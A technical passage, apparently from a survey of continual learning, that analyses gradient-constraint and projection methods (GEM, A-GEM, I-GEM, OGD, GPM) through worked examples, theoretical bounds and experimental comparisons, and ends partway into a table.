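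where the sum runs over the old tasks. Up to the error of the approximation, the old tasks escape forgetting only if Δ lies in directions in which every old loss is flat.

A test of the approximation used a small network trained on five rotated-digit tasks. At a learning rate of 0.00001, old losses rose by 0.30 on average. A prediction from the gradient at the old solution was off by 0.43 on average, more than the rise itself. The curvature term alone was off by 0.26, and the two terms together by 0.15. At a learning rate of 0.01, the parameters moved almost seven times as far and old losses rose by 2.26. The errors were 2.33 for the gradient term, 1.49 for the curvature term and 1.55 for both together. Results varied widely from run to run, but curvature was clearly the better guide. This is a harder test of the gradient approximation than its use in GEM, because it extrapolates from a single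 old gradient over all later training, whereas GEM computes a new one at each step.

For larger networks, Lanzillotta and colleagues removed from each update its components along the 10 or 20 sharpest directions of every old task. On a 20-task version of CIFAR-100, average forgetting in a ResNet fell from 0.29 without the constraint to 0.22 with 10 directions and 0.16 with 20. In a vision transformer, it fell from 0.25 to 0.16 and 0.11. The spread between runs was about 0.12, and all runs used a low learning rate to keep the solutions close together. In the rotated-digit experiment, a similar constraint helped little at the higher learning rate, as expected once the parameters leave the region where the approximation holds.

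Real networks also stop short of an exact minimum. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) reports the extreme eigenvalues of the Hessian at old solutions in four settings. In all four, the smallest eigenvalue was negative, with a magnitude between 5% and 14% of the largest. After training on a task has ended, a step can therefore still lower that task's loss through negative curvature, even when the inner product is zero.

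### A gradient estimated from stored examples

If the difference between g_k and ĝ_k, GEM's estimate from the stored examples, has length at most e, the true inner product is at least ⟨ĝ_k, d⟩ − e‖d‖, and the upper bound becomes

L_k(θ − ηd) − L_k(θ) ≤ −η⟨ĝ_k, d⟩ + ηe‖d‖ + (β/2)η²‖d‖².

Shortening the steps reduces the curvature error more than the sampling error. For d = (0, 2, 1) with η = 0.1 and e = 0.1, sampling could add 0.022 to the old loss and curvature 0.025. With steps a tenth as long, sampling could add 0.0022 and curvature 0.00025. Covering the same distance takes ten times as many of these steps, so the total possible increase from curvature falls by a factor of ten, while the total from sampling stays the same. Better or larger memories reduce the sampling error.

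Memory strength leaves some room for this error, as Liu and colleagues argued. The direction (0.5, 2.5, 1) has an inner product of 0.5 with the stored gradient of task 1. With η = 0.1, this guarantees that the loss on task 1 decreases as long as e is below about 0.046.

Ma and colleagues write the total change in an old loss as an exact sum of four parts: the gradient inner product, the mismatch between stored examples and the old task, the staleness of a gradient computed several steps earlier, and curvature. A constraint limits only the inner product. Each of the other three can raise or lower the old loss.

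Han and colleagues argue that memory error matters less than this suggests. They prove that its effect averages to zero over random draws of the memory, though not within a single run. Their proof treats the current parameters as independent of which examples the memory holds. That is true at the start of the new task, but each later step uses the memory, and the model can come to fit the stored examples better than the rest of the old task. Their measurements on CIFAR-100 are more reassuring. Even with very small memories, the estimated effect of memory error was much smaller than the effect of learning the new task.

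### What the optimizer does to the step

All the bounds apply to the actual change in the parameters. In plain gradient descent, that change is the projected gradient multiplied by the step size. Most modern training uses momentum, which averages recent gradients, or Adam, which also divides each entry of that average by an estimate of the recent size of that gradient entry.

Momentum doesn't violate the constraints if they stay fixed and the average starts from zero, because an average of permitted directions is also permitted. In GEM, however, the gradients on old tasks change at every step, so an average of directions that each satisfied an earlier constraint may violate the current one.

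Adam can violate even a fixed constraint. In the two-parameter example starting at (1, 0.8), the old gradient is (−0.2, −0.2) and the projected direction is (0.5, −0.5), so their inner product is zero. If recent gradients were twice as large in the second entry, Adam could turn the direction into a multiple of (0.5, −0.25), whose inner product with the old gradient is −0.05. The step would then raise the old loss to first order.

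*Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic problem with partial projection, which shrinks a gradient's component in a protected direction by a fraction α instead of removing it. Adam divides the update by its estimate of the component's size, which shrinks by the same fraction. The effective learning rate in that direction is therefore multiplied by 1/(1 − α), which cancels the protection. This calculation is exact only when the protected direction coincides with a single parameter, but it matched measurements within 8% for eight values of α in a language model with 256 million parameters.

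Hu and colleagues then trained the model on eight text domains in turn. When the domains overlapped heavily, four projection methods had forgetting scores of 12.5 to 12.8, barely below the 13.2 of an unprotected model. Replaying 0.5% of the old data gave 11.6. In an easier sequence, feeding projected gradients to both of Adam's averages gave 11.0, and computing the size estimate from the original gradients reduced this to 9.1. In the high-overlap sequence, the same correction with a fixed projection strength gave 14.1, worse than no protection. It worked there only with a rule that weakened the projection when overlap was high, which gave 9.4. The inflated learning rate is therefore only part of the explanation, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

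The obvious remedy is to project the step after Adam computes it. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) does this for reinforcement learning, where projecting the gradients before Adam had led to catastrophic forgetting on a sequence of three games. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) also projects the final step, because only that keeps the parameter changes exactly within the permitted directions.

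Exact compliance was not enough in Ma and colleagues' experiments. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to label the sentiment of text with codes, and tested whether it still gave old answers that it had produced correctly before. One version imposed a single constraint on the average gradient of the old examples, and another imposed a separate constraint for each category of old behavior. The table gives average percentages over eight runs:

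| Training | 23 original old questions | 120 further old questions, scored strictly | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 5.4 | 3.7 | 92.4 |
| One constraint, before Adam | 97.8 | 54.6 | 92.0 |
| One constraint, after Adam | 7.1 | 3.7 | 93.2 |
| Constraint per category, before Adam | 96.7 | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| Constraint per category, after Adam | 70.7 | 24.3 | 93.6 |
| Replay | 97.8 | 74.0 | 93.8 |

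With only one constraint, projecting after Adam satisfied the constraint but still lost most of the old answers. Projecting before Adam preserved far more of them, although it did not guarantee that the final update would satisfy the constraint. The comparison does not show why, because the order also changes the gradient history that Adam accumulates. With one constraint applied before Adam, accuracy on the original questions fell to 30% after 16 updates and later recovered. The constraint allows this recovery but does not require it.

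There were few old questions and the task was narrow, but the result still conflicts with the idea that forgetting under Adam comes mainly from violated constraints. In a model of this size, one inequality on an average gradient barely restricts the update. It also controls an average loss, while a single wrong token can make an answer wrong.

### Convergence with a memory

Han and colleagues apply the smoothness bound to a learner that takes a step of size a on stored examples and a step of size b on new ones. Grouping the terms that involve the new gradient g gives what they call the forgetting term:

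Γ = (β/2)b²‖g‖² − b(1 − aβ)⟨ĝ_old, g⟩,

where ĝ_old is the gradient on a batch of stored examples. The squared term is the curvature cost of the new-task step. The inner product lowers Γ when the old and new gradients agree and raises it when they conflict.

Their main theorem assumes β-smooth losses, gradients with limited variance, and a memory drawn at random from the old data. Let S be the number of steps and let a = c/√S for a constant c. The smallest expected squared length of the old-task gradient during the run is then at most

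(A/√S) [(Δ_old + Σ E[Γ])/c + βcσ²/2],

where Δ_old is the gap between the old loss at the start and its lowest possible value, σ² is the variance of the gradients, and A is close to 1 for small steps. Without the forgetting terms, this is the standard result for ordinary training, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√S. Han and colleagues conclude that the standard rate survives if b is always smaller than a. Otherwise, convergence on the old tasks is not guaranteed. GEM does not meet their condition, because it takes no step on the stored examples when the constraints already hold.

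The theorem offers less protection against forgetting than it appears to, because it concerns the smallest gradient at any point in the run, and a learner that has just finished its old tasks starts with a gradient near zero. Suppose the old loss is ½θ² and the new loss is ½(θ − 1)², with a single parameter θ starting at 0. If b is 0.9 times a, the condition holds, but θ settles at about 0.47 and the old loss rises from 0 to 0.11. The smallest old gradient in the run is still zero because the run started there. Over a long run, the average squared old gradient approaches 0.22, so this condition alone does not guarantee the standard rate for the average.

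The forgetting term has more practical support than the convergence rate. On CIFAR-100 divided into 20 tasks, methods with a larger cumulative Γ forgot more, and the gradient on the first task grew with Γ. Han and colleagues designed a method that adjusts a and b to keep Γ small. With five stored examples per class, it reduced forgetting on permuted digits from 0.07 under replay to 0.028 and raised accuracy from 76.2% to 88.2%. On CIFAR-100 it reduced forgetting from 0.09 to 0.028, but accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.7% because the new tasks learned more slowly. *On the Convergence of Continual Federated Learning Using Incrementally Aggregated Gradients* (2024) extends the analysis to training spread over many devices and bounds the cumulative forgetting term.

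### Alignment over a whole run

A bound on the loss itself comes from Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*. They study ordinary stochastic gradient descent with no protection, and assume that the loss on each example is β-smooth and that its gradient never exceeds a length L. Neither assumption requires a particular architecture or a convex loss. The expected rise in an old task's training loss is then at most

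−G + (βL²/2) Σ η_t²,

where G, the cumulative gradient alignment, is the expected sum of η_t times the inner product between the old and new gradients at each later step. This is the summed smoothness bound with d equal to the new gradient. More positive alignment lowers the limit on forgetting. The theorem does not ensure that alignment will be positive, since G depends on the path that training happens to take.

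The curvature term depends heavily on the learning-rate schedule. The table applies the theorem to one later task of 100 steps, with β = 1, L² = 5 and an initial rate of 0.1. The last column is the greatest distance the parameters could travel during that task:

| Schedule | Rate at step t of the later task | Limit on the curvature term | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 2.5 | 22.4 |
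| Decay that restarts with each task | 0.1/t | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Decay that continues across tasks | 0.1/(100 + t) | 0.0001 | 0.15 |

Continuing to decay the learning rate almost eliminates the curvature term, but mainly by preventing the parameters from moving. Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks. Continuous decay kept forgetting near zero but gave the lowest final accuracy of the three schedules. GEM had the best accuracy and backward transfer under the other two schedules, and its advantage was larger when the learning rate was constant. Under continuous decay, GEM did no better than unprotected training.

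The bound on an old task's loss on new data includes two generalization gaps, the differences between training and expected loss just after learning the task and at the end of the sequence. For convex losses and a constant learning rate c small enough for stable training, the gaps add at most 4cL²N/n, where N is the number of steps per task and n is the number of training examples. This part of the bound shrinks with more data and grows with longer training. The versions proved for nonconvex losses require a decaying learning rate.

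Zheng and colleagues' measurements on trained networks support the general trends more than they support using alignment to predict changes in old losses. With a constant learning rate, measured alignment was large and positive, especially for the earliest tasks, but the actual change in old losses was visibly far from the negative of that alignment. Curvature must account for most of the difference, apart from sampling error in the measured gradients. The difference was smaller when the learning rate decayed continuously and the steps were tiny. Zheng and colleagues did not compare the full numerical bound with observed forgetting, and they list smoothness and bounded gradients as assumptions that may be too restrictive in practice.

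### Bounds that use no gradients

*Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Friedman and Meir, 2024) also bounds forgetting, but without following the path of training. It treats the learner as a probability distribution over predictors. For any model and training algorithm with a bounded loss, the expected loss on an old task is at most the sum of the training loss on the new task, a penalty for how far the distribution has moved, a measure of how much the two tasks disagree, and terms that depend on sample size and the desired confidence.

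The bound applies to unseen old data and doesn't require smoothness or small steps. But it does require a value for the disagreement between tasks, which depends on the old data and can be hard to estimate. Friedman and Meir report that their approach gave tight bounds on several continual-learning problems. Because the disagreement term does not depend on the newly learned distribution, a learner can ignore it when minimizing the bound. The learner then fits the new task while staying close to the old distribution, which is much more like a penalty method than a constraint on individual gradients.

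## A-GEM and I-GEM: making the constraints cheaper

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) computes a separate gradient for every old task at every training step, so each step takes longer as the sequence grows. Two later methods reduce this computation. A-GEM (averaged GEM) replaces all the constraints with a single one on the average loss over the old tasks. I-GEM (iterative GEM) keeps one constraint per old task, but applies the constraints to a small set of trainable parameters and solves the projection only approximately.

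### One constraint on the average

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, introduced the averaged version. At each step, the algorithm draws a random batch of examples from the memories of all old tasks together and computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, g_ref. It then solves

minimize ½‖d − g‖² subject to ⟨g_ref, d⟩ ≥ 0.

If the new task's gradient g satisfies the constraint, the algorithm uses it unchanged. Otherwise the solution follows from the same Lagrangian argument as for GEM, with a single multiplier α. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = g + αg_ref. The smallest correction that satisfies the constraint brings the inner product to exactly zero, so

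⟨g, g_ref⟩ + α‖g_ref‖² = 0, and therefore α = −⟨g, g_ref⟩/‖g_ref‖².

Substituting this value of α gives the projection:

d = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩/‖g_ref‖²) g_ref.

A-GEM removes the part of g that points against g_ref, which takes two inner products and no quadratic program. When there is only one old task and the batch includes that task's whole memory, A-GEM gives the same direction as GEM without memory strength.

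They differ as soon as there are two old tasks. In the three-parameter example, g is (−1, 2, 1) and the old gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), has an inner product of 0.5 with g, so A-GEM leaves the step unchanged. The average improves, but task 1 gets worse, with an inner product of −1, while task 2 improves, with an inner product of 2. GEM would have changed the direction to (0, 2, 1) to protect task 1.

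Projecting the gradient doesn't necessarily protect task 1 either. If g were (−3, 2, 1), its inner product with the average would be −0.5, and A-GEM would return (−2.5, 2.5, 1). The average old loss would stay the same to first order, but only because the decrease in task 2's loss would cancel the increase in task 1's.

Sampling is another source of error. Suppose all examples of a task have the same gradient and a fraction p of the batch comes from task 1. In the original example, g_ref is then (p, 1 − p, 0) and its inner product with g is 2 − 3p, so A-GEM corrects the step only when more than two thirds of the batch happens to come from task 1.

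### Which guarantee A-GEM gives up

GEM prevents a first-order rise in the stored loss of each old task, whereas A-GEM prevents one only in their average. With 19 old tasks, A-GEM would allow a step whose inner product with one task's gradient was −18 if it was +1 with each of the others. The constraint doesn't limit how much a single task's loss can rise, though the problem partly corrects itself because a task's gradient often grows as its loss rises, which gives it more influence on the average.

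GEM already provides A-GEM's guarantee when both use the same stored examples, because a direction with a nonnegative inner product for every old task also has a nonnegative average inner product. In the original example, GEM even gives the old tasks a better average (1 against 0.5). Chaudhry and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which GEM has the better guarantee against worst-case forgetting and A-GEM has the better guarantee for average accuracy. Pomponi, Scardapane and colleagues (2019) repeat this description in *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization*, but the part about averages is misleading.

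A-GEM's main advantage is that it restricts learning on the new task less than GEM does. When the second old gradient is (−3, −1, 0), GEM must cut the new task's rate of improvement from 6 to 1 to avoid harming either old task. The average old gradient is then (−1, −0.5, 0), whose inner product with g is zero, so A-GEM keeps the full rate of 6. By allowing a loss on task 1, A-GEM can raise average accuracy across all tasks, including the new one.

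### The 2018 comparison

Chaudhry and colleagues tested the methods on sequences of 20 tasks. They used the first three to choose settings such as the learning rate, then trained a fresh network on the other 17 in a single pass. Each permuted-digit task had 60,000 training images, compared with 1,000 in the original GEM experiments. The table gives final average accuracy, forgetting (the average drop from a task's best earlier accuracy) and training time on a GPU:

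| Method | Permuted digits: accuracy, forgetting | Time | CIFAR-100: accuracy, forgetting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 47.9%, 0.51 | 186 s | 42.9%, 0.25 | 105 s |
| EWC | 68.3%, 0.29 | 403 s | 42.4%, 0.26 | 250 s |
| GEM | 89.5%, 0.06 | 3,442 s | 61.2%, 0.06 | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1%, 0.06 | 477 s | 62.9%, 0.07 | 449 s |
| Joint training | 95.3% | not given | 68.3% | not given |

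A-GEM matched GEM in accuracy and forgetting. Its 1.7-point lead on CIFAR-100 is within the variation of about 2.2 points between its five runs. Chaudhry and colleagues write that A-GEM is about 100 times faster than GEM, but in their own timings it took about a seventh of GEM's time on permuted digits and a twelfth on CIFAR-100. They also report a tenfold reduction in memory, which is consistent with a sequence of 20 tasks because GEM stores roughly one gradient per task and A-GEM needs only two.

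On CIFAR-100, computation time depended on more than the number of old examples. The memory held 65 examples per task, and A-GEM's reference batch of up to 1,300 could include them all, so both methods processed about the same number of stored images. A-GEM's speedup must have come mostly from processing them in one pass instead of up to 16, and from avoiding the quadratic program. On permuted digits, by contrast, A-GEM sampled 256 examples from a memory that grew to about 4,000.

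GEM also had to correct its steps more often than A-GEM. Late in the sequences, almost every step violated at least one of GEM's constraints, while violations of A-GEM's single constraint leveled off at a much lower rate. Chaudhry and colleagues count this as a further reduction in computation. But A-GEM therefore takes the uncorrected gradient step more often, including when that step harms performance on an individual task.

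The per-task guarantee worked well on the stored examples but made little difference on new ones. On CIFAR-100, the largest accuracy drop on any one task was 0.05 for GEM and 0.15 for A-GEM on the stored images, but 0.14 and 0.15 on test images. GEM ended with 97.1% accuracy on the stored images and 61.2% on the test images, a sign of heavy overfitting to the memory. A-GEM reached only 72.1% on the stored images but did slightly better on the test images. With so few examples stored per task, strictly constraining each memory gave little extra protection to the task as a whole.

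A third variant, stochastic GEM, picks one old task at random at each step and enforces only that task's constraint. It reached 88.2% accuracy on permuted digits but 56.2% on CIFAR-100, with forgetting of 0.12. Averaging over all the old tasks was therefore a better way to save computation than picking one at random.

Chaudhry and colleagues ran A-GEM, but not GEM, on larger networks that classified birds and animals. On the animal tasks, A-GEM reached 42.2% accuracy, compared with 30.3% for an unprotected network and 64.8% for joint training. A-GEM's forgetting was slightly higher than the unprotected network's (0.05 against 0.04), so it must have been more accurate because it learned the tasks better in the first place, perhaps partly because the tuning procedure had given it a learning rate ten times as high.

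### Keeping separate constraints

The projection can take less computation while still keeping the old tasks separate. Liu and colleagues approximate the solution to the dual problem by treating the old-task gradients as perpendicular to one another, which gives each task the multiplier −⟨g, g_k⟩/‖g_k‖². This is A-GEM's formula applied to each task separately. They then raise any multiplier below the memory-strength floor to that floor. With their split constraints, they reached 75.4% on CIFAR-100 using this approximation and 75.5% using the exact solution.

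They justify the shortcut by noting that random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular. But gradients from real tasks are not random, and the shortcut fails when correcting the step for one task harms another. With old gradients (1, 0, 0) and (−3, −1, 0) and a floor of zero, the shortcut returns (0, 2, 1), which protects task 1 but has an inner product of −2 with task 2's gradient. I-GEM accounts for these interactions by refining the multipliers over several iterations.

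### LoRA and constraints on an adapter

Tekmen, Yin and Tong (2026), in *GEM-Style Constraints for PEFT with Dual Gradient Projection in LoRA*, designed I-GEM for language models fine-tuned with LoRA. LoRA freezes the model's original weights. For a chosen m × n weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B (m × r) and A (r × n), where r is called the rank. The model then uses W + BA in place of W, usually with BA multiplied by a constant. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, a rank of 8 means training 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576. The trainable matrices together are called an adapter.

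GEM's constraints carry over to the adapter directly. Let φ be the list of adapter parameters and J the matrix of rates at which the full model's weights change as φ changes. A small adapter change Δφ changes the weights by approximately JΔφ. Its inner product with an old-task gradient g_k is

⟨g_k, JΔφ⟩ = ⟨Jᵀg_k, Δφ⟩,

and Jᵀg_k is simply the gradient of the old loss with respect to the adapter. A constraint on the adapter gradient therefore has the same first-order effect as one on the full model, given that only the adapter moves. The "closest" permitted direction can differ, though, because I-GEM measures distance between adapter gradients and not between the resulting changes in the model.

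The first-order approximation has an extra source of error here. If a step changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA, the product changes by ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA. The constraint omits the third term, which is proportional to the square of the step size.

### Solving the dual with a fixed budget

I-GEM starts from GEM's dual problem, which has one multiplier λ_k per old task. For any set of multipliers, the current direction is d = g + Σ λ_k g_k, where all gradients are now adapter gradients. The derivative of the dual objective with respect to λ_k is ⟨g_k, d⟩, so each iteration applies the rule

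λ_k ← max(0, λ_k − s⟨g_k, d⟩).

The rule raises an old task's multiplier if the current direction would harm that task and lowers it, though never below zero, if the direction would help. The step size s is somewhat less than the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue of GGᵀ, the matrix of inner products between old-task gradients. Tekmen and colleagues scale each old gradient to length one, which does not change the constraints. They also start each solution from the previous training step's multipliers, resetting them to zero when a new task begins.

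The experiments used three iterations per training step. For the original pair of old gradients, which are perpendicular, three iterations starting from zero are nearly enough. With s = 0.8, task 1's inner product rises from −1 to −0.008. The harder pair, (1, 0, 0) and (−3, −1, 0), gives the following results, again with a step size of 0.8 divided by the largest eigenvalue:

| Method | Direction d | ⟨g_1, d⟩ | ⟨g_2, d⟩ | New task's rate ⟨g, d⟩ |
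|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM (same as the plain gradient) | (−1, 2, 1) | −1 | 1 | 6 |
| Liu and colleagues' shortcut, floor of zero | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| I-GEM, three iterations from zero | (−0.33, 1.96, 1) | −0.33 | −0.97 | 5.24 |
| GEM, solved exactly | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After three iterations, the direction harms both old tasks, although the plain gradient harmed only one. The multipliers would need more than 200 iterations to come within 1% of the exact solution. Reusing the previous multipliers helps if the gradients change slowly, since the iterations then accumulate over many training steps. Tekmen and colleagues prove that the error in the dual objective shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of iterations, but this does not guarantee that three iterations satisfy the constraints. They also pass the projected gradient to an optimizer such as AdamW, whose update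 can violate a constraint even if the projected gradient satisfies it.

### Projection time and total time

The experiments used GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and adapters of rank 8 on three kinds of weight matrix. Given GPT-2's dimensions, the adapters have about 2.2 million parameters, or 0.6% of the model. This makes old-task gradients much cheaper to store. Tekmen and colleagues measured the average time for a projection on an Nvidia H100 GPU:

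| Method | Time per projection | Final average accuracy | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 1.96 s | 77.45% ± 3.26 | −0.104 ± 0.037 |
| A-GEM | 0.0002 s | 76.01% ± 1.79 | −0.103 ± 0.037 |
| I-GEM | 0.0022 s | 77.41% ± 3.25 | −0.110 ± 0.018 |

I-GEM's projection was about 900 times as fast as GEM's and a tenth as fast as A-GEM's. But GEM's quadratic program had at most two variables here, because the sequence had only three tasks. A problem that small can be solved exactly by checking four cases: neither constraint is active, only the first is, only the second is, or both are.

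The exact solution would also have needed less work on long vectors. With two old tasks, it takes three inner products to compute GGᵀ, while I-GEM's three iterations perform 12 operations of similar size. By this count, three iterations take less work than computing GGᵀ only when there are more than 11 old tasks. The large saving therefore probably comes more from replacing a slow general-purpose solver and keeping the work on the GPU than from approximating the answer. McAlister and colleagues note that such solvers usually run on the CPU, so every training step must move gradients off the GPU and back.

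I-GEM still has the bottleneck that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato identified in GEM, which is computing the old gradients. At every step, it runs a forward and a backward pass on each old task's memory. LoRA somewhat reduces the computation in these passes because it skips the gradients for the frozen weights, but each pass must still go through the whole model.

Tekmen and colleagues do not report total training times. To see how much the projection could matter, suppose that every gradient calculation takes 0.1 seconds, whether on new or stored examples, and that the projection times stay as measured:

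| Method | Time per step with 2 old tasks | Time per step with 19 old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 2.26 s | 3.96 s |
| I-GEM | 0.30 s | 2.00 s |
| A-GEM | 0.20 s | 0.20 s |

Under these assumptions, cutting the projection time by a factor of 900 makes the whole step 7.5 times as fast with two old tasks but only twice as fast with 19. As the sequence grows, computing gradients for old tasks takes up a larger share of I-GEM's time, while A-GEM still needs only one extra pass.

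### What three news tasks can show

All three tasks came from AG News, a collection of news items labeled as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The labels meant the same thing in every task, but their proportions changed. For example, sports dominated one task and technology another. Tekmen and colleagues chose this design because ordinary splits of the collection are so similar that forgetting is hard to see. The design tests whether a classifier can handle changes in how common each label is, which is easier than learning a new skill while keeping an old one.

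The results do not show which method is more accurate. I-GEM's lead of 1.4 points over A-GEM is smaller than the spread of either method over five runs, although Tekmen and colleagues call I-GEM "decisively more accurate". Average forgetting was about ten points for GEM, A-GEM and I-GEM. The methods also had little opportunity to differ, because there are no constraints during the first task and only one during the second. With one constraint, GEM differs from A-GEM only in how it samples the memory and in its memory strength of 0.3, which gives the old task extra weight. Old tasks could conflict with each other only during the third task.

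Two rows may also have been swapped in one of the original tables. GEM's average and spread nearly match I-GEM's for accuracy, but A-GEM's for backward transfer. The differences would be too small for a swap to matter.

More importantly, the comparison includes neither LoRA without constraints nor LoRA with replay, so it cannot show whether any of the constraints reduced forgetting. Omitting replay is a serious gap because GEM forgot much more than replay in the language-model experiments of *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025). The AG News experiment shows that separate constraints on a LoRA adapter can run on a GPU with very little projection time. Showing that they justify the extra gradient calculations would require a longer sequence of tasks that conflict more strongly, and the total training time for every method.

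## Orthogonal projection: forbidding movement along old-task directions

GEM and its variants forbid steps that raise old losses to first order but allow steps that lower them. Orthogonal projection forbids both. It imposes the "leave alone" condition by removing from the new task's gradient g every component that lies in the space spanned by the stored directions. If the columns of a matrix M are perpendicular vectors of length one that span this space, the result is

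d = g − MMᵀg.

In the three-parameter example, g is (−1, 2, 1) and the old gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Projecting out both leaves (0, 0, 1):

| Method | Direction d | ⟨g_1, d⟩ | ⟨g_2, d⟩ | New task's rate ⟨g, d⟩ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (−1, 2, 1) | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| GEM | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both methods remove the harm to task 1. Projection also removes the second entry of the gradient, which would have helped both task 2 and the new task, so the new task improves a fifth as fast as it does under GEM. As with GEM, a small enough step lowers the new task's loss unless d is zero.

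The result depends only on the space that the old gradients span, not on whether the tasks conflict. Suppose a third old task has the gradient (0, 0, 1). GEM would still use (0, 2, 1), which also improves that task, but projection would leave no direction to move in. Each independent stored direction removes one dimension from the space of possible updates, even when moving along it would help both the old and new tasks.

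### Storing the gradients of old outputs

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first of the two main versions, Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD). After each task, OGD stores gradients of the network's outputs on some of that task's examples, whereas GEM uses gradients of the loss. By the chain rule, the loss gradient on an example is the output gradient multiplied by the error in the output. If the network fits the example perfectly, the loss gradient is therefore zero, but the output gradient still identifies the parameter changes that would alter the output.

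In the two-parameter model at (1, 1), for example, the old loss gradient is zero, so GEM's first step damages the old task. But the gradient of the old output, θ₁ + θ₂, is still (1, 1). Removing the component along (1, 1) from the new task's gradient, (1, 0), leaves (0.5, −0.5), which keeps the old output at 2 from the first step onward. OGD does this without computing the Hessian.

A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs, so it has ten gradients per example. Farajtabar and colleagues kept only the gradient for the correct class, which worked slightly better than keeping all ten or their average. They stored 200 gradients per task and found diminishing returns beyond that. Before storing a gradient, OGD uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure to subtract the gradient's components along those already in memory, so that the stored vectors are perpendicular to one another.

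OGD computes its stored gradients once, at the end of the old task, and cannot recompute them later because it keeps no old data. In a nonlinear network, the output gradients change as the parameters move, so the stored ones can go out of date. OGD therefore works best when the parameters stay near the old solution. Farajtabar and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 because larger rates increased forgetting.

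Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that OGD is robust to forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization of very wide networks in which output gradients hardly change during training. Their study of OGD in practice suggests that changes in this kernel, and so in the gradients, are an important limit on the theory.

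### Storing the directions of old inputs

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) introduces a method, GPM, that needs much less storage. For each layer of the network, GPM stores the main directions of the inputs that the layer received on old tasks.

The reason this works is easiest to see in a single linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If the target is t and the loss is ½‖Wx − t‖², the gradient with respect to W is

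G = (Wx − t)xᵀ.

Every row of G is a multiple of x, so training on an example changes the weights only along that example's input. Now let the columns of M span the old inputs. GPM replaces G with

D = G − GMMᵀ.

For an old input x_old in that span, MMᵀx_old = x_old, so Dx_old = Gx_old − Gx_old = 0. After a step of size η, the layer's output on the old input is

(W − ηD)x_old = Wx_old − ηDx_old = Wx_old.

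The output is exactly the same as before, for any step size and any number of steps. Because this result doesn't rely on approximating the loss, the curvature errors that accumulate under GEM don't arise.

The guarantee extends to a whole network. If the first layer's outputs on an old example stay the same, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, so its own projected update leaves its outputs unchanged too, and so on to the last layer. Activation functions between the layers don't affect this. Other trainable parts could still change the outputs, so Saha and colleagues used networks without bias terms and, after the first task, stopped training the batch-normalization parameters, which rescale each layer's signals.

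In the two-parameter model, the old input and the gradient of the old output are the same vector, (1, 1), so OGD and GPM make the same update. In deeper networks, OGD preserves selected final outputs to first order, while GPM preserves the outputs of every layer exactly for any input in the stored space.

Storing every input direction would soon leave none free for new tasks, so GPM stores only those that account for most of the inputs. After training on a task, it runs 100 to 300 of the task's examples through the network and collects the inputs to each layer in a matrix. Singular value decomposition then finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the inputs they account for. GPM keeps the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values make up at least a fraction ε of the total. If the singular values are 10, 3 and 1, their squares are 100, 9 and 1. With ε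 = 0.95, GPM keeps the first two directions, which account for 99.1% of the total. It leaves the third free, so later updates along it can slightly change the old outputs.

For each later task, GPM first subtracts the part of the inputs that the stored directions cover, then adds only as many new directions as it needs to reach ε. For convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to many small patches of an image, GPM uses the patches in place of whole inputs. Saha and colleagues used values of ε between 0.95 and 1. On CIFAR-100, higher values reduced forgetting and raised accuracy, although a value too close to 1 can leave too few directions for learning new tasks.

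### Memory, computation and free space

Saha and colleagues compared the methods on ten permuted-digit tasks, using a network with 89,400 weights. The storage figures below follow from their settings, and the times are for the whole sequence on one GPU:

| | GEM | OGD | GPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | 1,000 old images | 200 output gradients per task | Main input directions of each layer |
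| Numbers stored after ten tasks | 0.78 million | 179 million | 0.44 million |
| Extra work at each step | One gradient per old task, then a quadratic program | An inner product with every stored gradient | A matrix projection in each layer |
| Training time | 1,639 s | 1,658 s | 245 s |

OGD's main practical obstacle is storage. For a model with seven billion parameters, 200 gradients at two bytes per number would take 2.8 terabytes for each task. GPM's storage has a fixed limit of n² numbers for a layer with n inputs, because the layer has at most n independent input directions and each is a list of n numbers.

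GPM was faster than GEM because it needs no gradients on old tasks. It does its extra processing once per task, when it decomposes the inputs. This step took 0.2% of the training time on permuted digits but 30% on 20 tasks from miniImageNet, a collection of photographs. The network trained for only ten epochs per task on miniImageNet, and replay was faster than GPM there, taking 2,775 seconds compared with 3,387.

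GPM saves memory but uses up the free space much faster. A stored direction applies to every row of a weight matrix, so in a layer with 100 outputs it blocks 100 dimensions of the parameter space. An OGD gradient blocks only one. In one run on the ten permuted-digit tasks, the bases grew as follows:

| Layer | Input dimensions | Used after task 1 | Used after task 6 | Used after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
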